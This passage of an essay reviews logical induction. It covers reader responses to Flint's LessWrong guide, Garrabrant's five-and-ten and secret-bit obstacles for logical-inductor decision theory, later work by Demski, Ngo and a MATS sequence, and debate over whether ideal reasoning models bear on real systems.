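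It is also unclear what a logical inductor should believe when it supposes something false. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once the theorem was proved, anything could be derived from that assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor's answers to be reasonable while the proof is still far off, but they have no theorem guaranteeing this. A LessWrong question, *what happens with logical induction when*, suggests a different design, in which traders with unlimited money bet on the axioms and no theorem prover settles the bets. It asks whether prices would still converge if the axioms were inconsistent, and whether basic arithmetic would survive if one of these traders were convinced that Fermat's last theorem is false.

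## How readers responded and what became of logical induction

Readers liked Flint's post but did not discuss it much. A March 2026 copy of LessWrong's index of posts on logical induction lists it with 163 points, eight comments and one review. Mark Xu's 2021 guide to the same theory had 152 points and 20 comments. The score is not a count of voters, because LessWrong gives experienced users stronger votes. It also doesn't show whether the people who approved of the post followed its budget calculation.

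One comment matters more than the rest because, judging by Flint's reply of "Thanks Scott", it was very likely written by Scott Garrabrant, first author of the 2016 paper. The commenter calls the post accurate "for the most part" and credits Flint with understanding the theory, but doesn't say what, if anything, is inaccurate.

The longest exchange was about trading policies. A reader asked whether a trading algorithm produces a new policy at every update, perhaps with access to the history of updates. Flint confirmed that it does and said that this seems a little weird, but that the reasoner can't solve for the prices without the whole formula. The reader later added that Xu's guide seemed to give trading algorithms the history of prices instead. In the 2016 paper, the trading algorithm receives only the number of the current update, but the formulas it writes can look up past prices.

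Another reader spotted a missing number in Flint's line on non-dogmatism, and Flint fixed it. Nobody mentioned the reversed signs in the sky example or disputed the claim that computability is the point of the theory. In a short note, apparently the review, a reader praised the "alternative presentation" on the grounds that important ideas should be accessible to people who think in different ways. The responses are decent evidence that some readers found the post clear and useful, but apart from the comment that seems to be Garrabrant's, they are weak evidence about whether the post is right.

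### Code, prose and philosophy

Xu's *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* summarizes the paper's main ideas and arguments in prose for people "without much mathematical training" and gives the section of the paper behind each point. It is better than Flint's post for learning why a theorem holds. Flint's post lists nine groups of results without proofs, but readers can change a trading formula, rerun the search and see the resulting price. Its type signatures also make it hard to confuse a trading algorithm with the policy it produces, although the question in the comments shows that this can still happen.

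Abram Demski's essays are about what the theory implies for reasoning in general. *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2018) is about what happens to Bayesian advice on forming beliefs without the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Radical Probabilism* (2020) argues that a rational reasoner can change its beliefs in ways other than by conditioning on an observation. The essays drew 36 and 49 comments respectively, far more than Flint's post, perhaps because a philosophical claim gives people more to disagree with than a tutorial does. The 2018 essay also worked as an explanation for at least one reader, who said it "actually got me to understand how logical induction works".

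### The five-and-ten problem

Flint hoped the guide would be a starting point for "deep investigations" of the theory. Some of the most important investigations were already several years old. An obvious use for a logical inductor is to help an agent make decisions. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* described two reasons why this is difficult in April 2017.

In the first example, an agent can take either $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it would get from each option, then picks the one with the higher estimate. It should take the $10, but Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors it takes the $5 every time.

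Suppose one trading algorithm starts with most of the wealth and uses it to bet that the 10 would be worthless. The bets are conditional, so they are cancelled if the agent takes the 5. The algorithm can build them from ordinary tokens. For example, if the credence in "the agent takes the 10" is 0.10 and the credence in "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" is 0.09, the algorithm buys one token of the second sentence for 9 cents and sells 0.9 tokens of the first, also for 9 cents.

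| What happens | Token bought pays | Tokens sold cost | Result for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets nothing | $1 | $0.90 | +$0.10 |
| The agent takes the 10 and keeps it | $0 | $0.90 | −$0.90 |

These credences imply a 90% chance that the 10 is worthless if the agent takes it, so the agent expects about $1 from the 10 and takes the 5. The algorithm breaks even and can make the same bet again at the next update. Other algorithms might correctly value the 10 at $10, but they can't make money from this, because the agent never takes the 10 and their bets are cancelled too. They can push down the credence that the agent will take the 10, but the 90% is a ratio of two credences and can stay the same while both shrink.

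The criterion allows this because it doesn't specify the order of the trading algorithms or their weights. It rules out bad credences only if a trading algorithm can eventually profit from them.

One possible fix is to make the agent explore by taking each action at random with a small probability. The wealthy algorithm then loses money whenever the agent happens to take the 10, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time. But an agent that makes many decisions would sometimes do something disastrous while exploring.

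Garrabrant thought there was a worse problem. An agent that takes an action at random may learn the wrong thing about what happens when it takes that action on purpose. Suppose the agent keeps what it takes and also gets a bonus of up to $100, in proportion to the logical inductor's credence that it will take the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get about $105. But the logical inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same on the rare occasions when the agent explores by taking the $10, and the agent gets about $110. The agent concludes that the $10 is better and switches. The credence that it will take the $5 then falls, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with about $10. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that is trying to copy it.

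### Commitments made too late

Garrabrant's second obstacle involves a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent knows the bit. A much more powerful predictor doesn't, but it can work out what the agent would do in either case. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, but only if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0.

If the reward is $100, an agent that hasn't seen the bit yet should commit to taking the 5 if the bit is 0. This costs $5 half the time and earns $100 the other half, an average gain of $47.50. But once the agent has seen a 0, there is no reward left to win, so it takes the 10. If it has seen a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. So it almost always takes the 10 and misses the reward.

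Garrabrant compared this contrived-looking set-up to poker and to keeping quiet in a way that doesn't reveal whether you have a secret. An agent that could foresee the situation would want to rewrite its own decision procedure, which suggests that its behavior would be hard to predict.

In a Bayesian setting, updateless decision theory deals with this by having the agent choose the best plan using its original probabilities. Garrabrant didn't know how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose credences don't come from updating one fixed starting distribution.

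Commenters disagreed about how much the five-and-ten example shows. One pointed out that an agent powerful enough to prove things about itself doesn't have this problem. Another agreed that a logical inductor would handle the simple version if it respected propositional logic and gave credence 1 to everything already proved, but said the example stands in for harder decisions where no such proof is available. A third asked whether the wealthy trading algorithm was typical of the difficulty. The reply was that nobody can analyse the behaviour of logical inductors very precisely, so researchers often have to study the worst case. The commenter also expected such problems in superintelligent agents, but called this "a difficult question".

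### After 2022

The LessWrong index lists 22 posts from 2016 to 2021 and 13 from after Flint's. Eight of those 13 have six points or fewer, and one is about the economy. The most popular, with 80 points, announces a paper on infra-Bayesianism, a separate theory for reasoners that can't describe their whole environment. Interest seems to have faded, although the index is not a complete record of research because users choose which posts go into it. There is no sign that Flint's guide prompted the later work.

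Demski returned to the subject with two posts, *Market Logic I* on 22 November 2025 and *Market Logic II* the next day. By March 2026 they had 36 and 24 points respectively.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had earlier criticised logical induction in passing for putting credences on propositions, has since called it a major step toward a formal account of how science works. Bayesian reasoning requires the true hypothesis to be included from the start, whereas a trading algorithm, like a scientific theory, can be introduced later and cover only its own subject. Ngo also pointed out gaps in the comparison. For example, trading algorithms earn nothing for explaining old evidence and can't inherit credit from earlier versions of themselves.

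Ngo suggested that an algorithm's wealth might be something like a degree of truth, though not exactly, because dividing the wealth among several versions of a theory would not make any of them less true. One commenter objected that the 2016 algorithm doesn't support even this loose comparison, because its initial weights depend on an arbitrary ordering and it keeps running all the trading algorithms, however badly they have done. The commenter preferred bounded rational inductive agents, a related theory in which hypotheses bid for control of decisions and drop out when they run out of money.

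Ngo also mentored a 2026 sequence of posts that tries to build on the theory. The sequence came out of an extension of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced ones. The first post proposes two lines of research.

One idea is to explain actions and goals as kinds of belief. If something in the world carries out some of a predictor's beliefs, an accurate predictor will learn that certain things happen whenever it believes they will, and these are its actions. Its goals are outcomes it considers likely and that depend on those actions. Awkwardly, if having a choice just means being uncertain about what you will conclude, a logical inductor gradually loses its ability to choose, because its credences settle down.

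The other line of research starts from the five-and-ten problem but interprets the agent's choice of the 5 as a preference rather than a mistake. On this view, the preference comes from the order of the agent's trading algorithms, and a different order would give it a different preference. A reviewer worried that this defines preferences purely by what an agent does. The worry seems justified here, since Garrabrant's agent is programmed to get as much money as it can and takes the 5 only because it has a false belief about the 10.

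### Is the criterion overkill?

The same sequence criticizes the theory it builds on, calling logical inductors "total overkill". Its example is the binary digits of pi, which look random, so a sensible reasoner with limited time would give each one a credence of about 0.5 until it had computed it. But from some point on, a logical inductor's credence about the nth digit must be close to the correct value, 0 or 1, by update n.

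This is consistent with the result about very distant digits, which covers only digits that no trading algorithm can compute in time. A trading algorithm can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so it could profit if the credence stayed at 0.5.

The objection still has force, because "polynomial time" includes programs that take n^100 steps. A logical inductor for arithmetic eventually has to match all of them, so it can't run in polynomial time itself. For any polynomial limit, there are yes-or-no questions that take somewhat longer to answer, and a reasoner that kept to the limit would get infinitely many of them wrong. A trading algorithm with a little more time could profit from these errors forever.

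People usually approximate a theory that is too demanding to follow exactly, but the sequence argues that it's hard to see how to approximate "try everything". A program can't safely skip a trading algorithm because its weight is tiny, since unlimited gains multiplied by a tiny weight are still unlimited. The sequence suggests protecting the credences only against simple trading algorithms, but its author had not found a version that seemed principled.

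### Ideal reasoners and real systems

This reflects an older dispute about agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical theories of reasoning and agency as groundwork for AI alignment. Critics say that the field has produced ideal models without connecting them to systems that people build. One LessWrong reader compared developing decision theories without considering how much computation they need to designing a vehicle without considering drag, and added that nobody needed Solomonoff's theory to build neural networks. The comparison is a little unfair to logical induction, which was designed for reasoners with limited time, but it mostly holds because the algorithm was designed without considering how much computation it needs.

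Defenders reply that practical systems may come close enough to the criterion for its lessons to apply to them. Nobody has to run the 2016 algorithm to learn from it, just as an engineer can learn from the theory of a perfect heat engine without building one. Garrabrant made a similar argument about the two obstacles, which he thought were general enough to affect other frameworks. If an agent with an idealised reasoner inside it still fails to take $10 over $5, a better reasoner alone won't fix the problem.

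The difficulty with this reply is that the logical induction criterion provides no number for how "close" a system comes to satisfying it, because any finite record of credences is compatible with it. Engineers, by contrast, can compare a real engine's efficiency with the theoretical limit. Researchers could usefully test a system by measuring how much a fixed set of simple trading algorithms wins from its stated probabilities over, say, a thousand questions, but this would not test the criterion itself.
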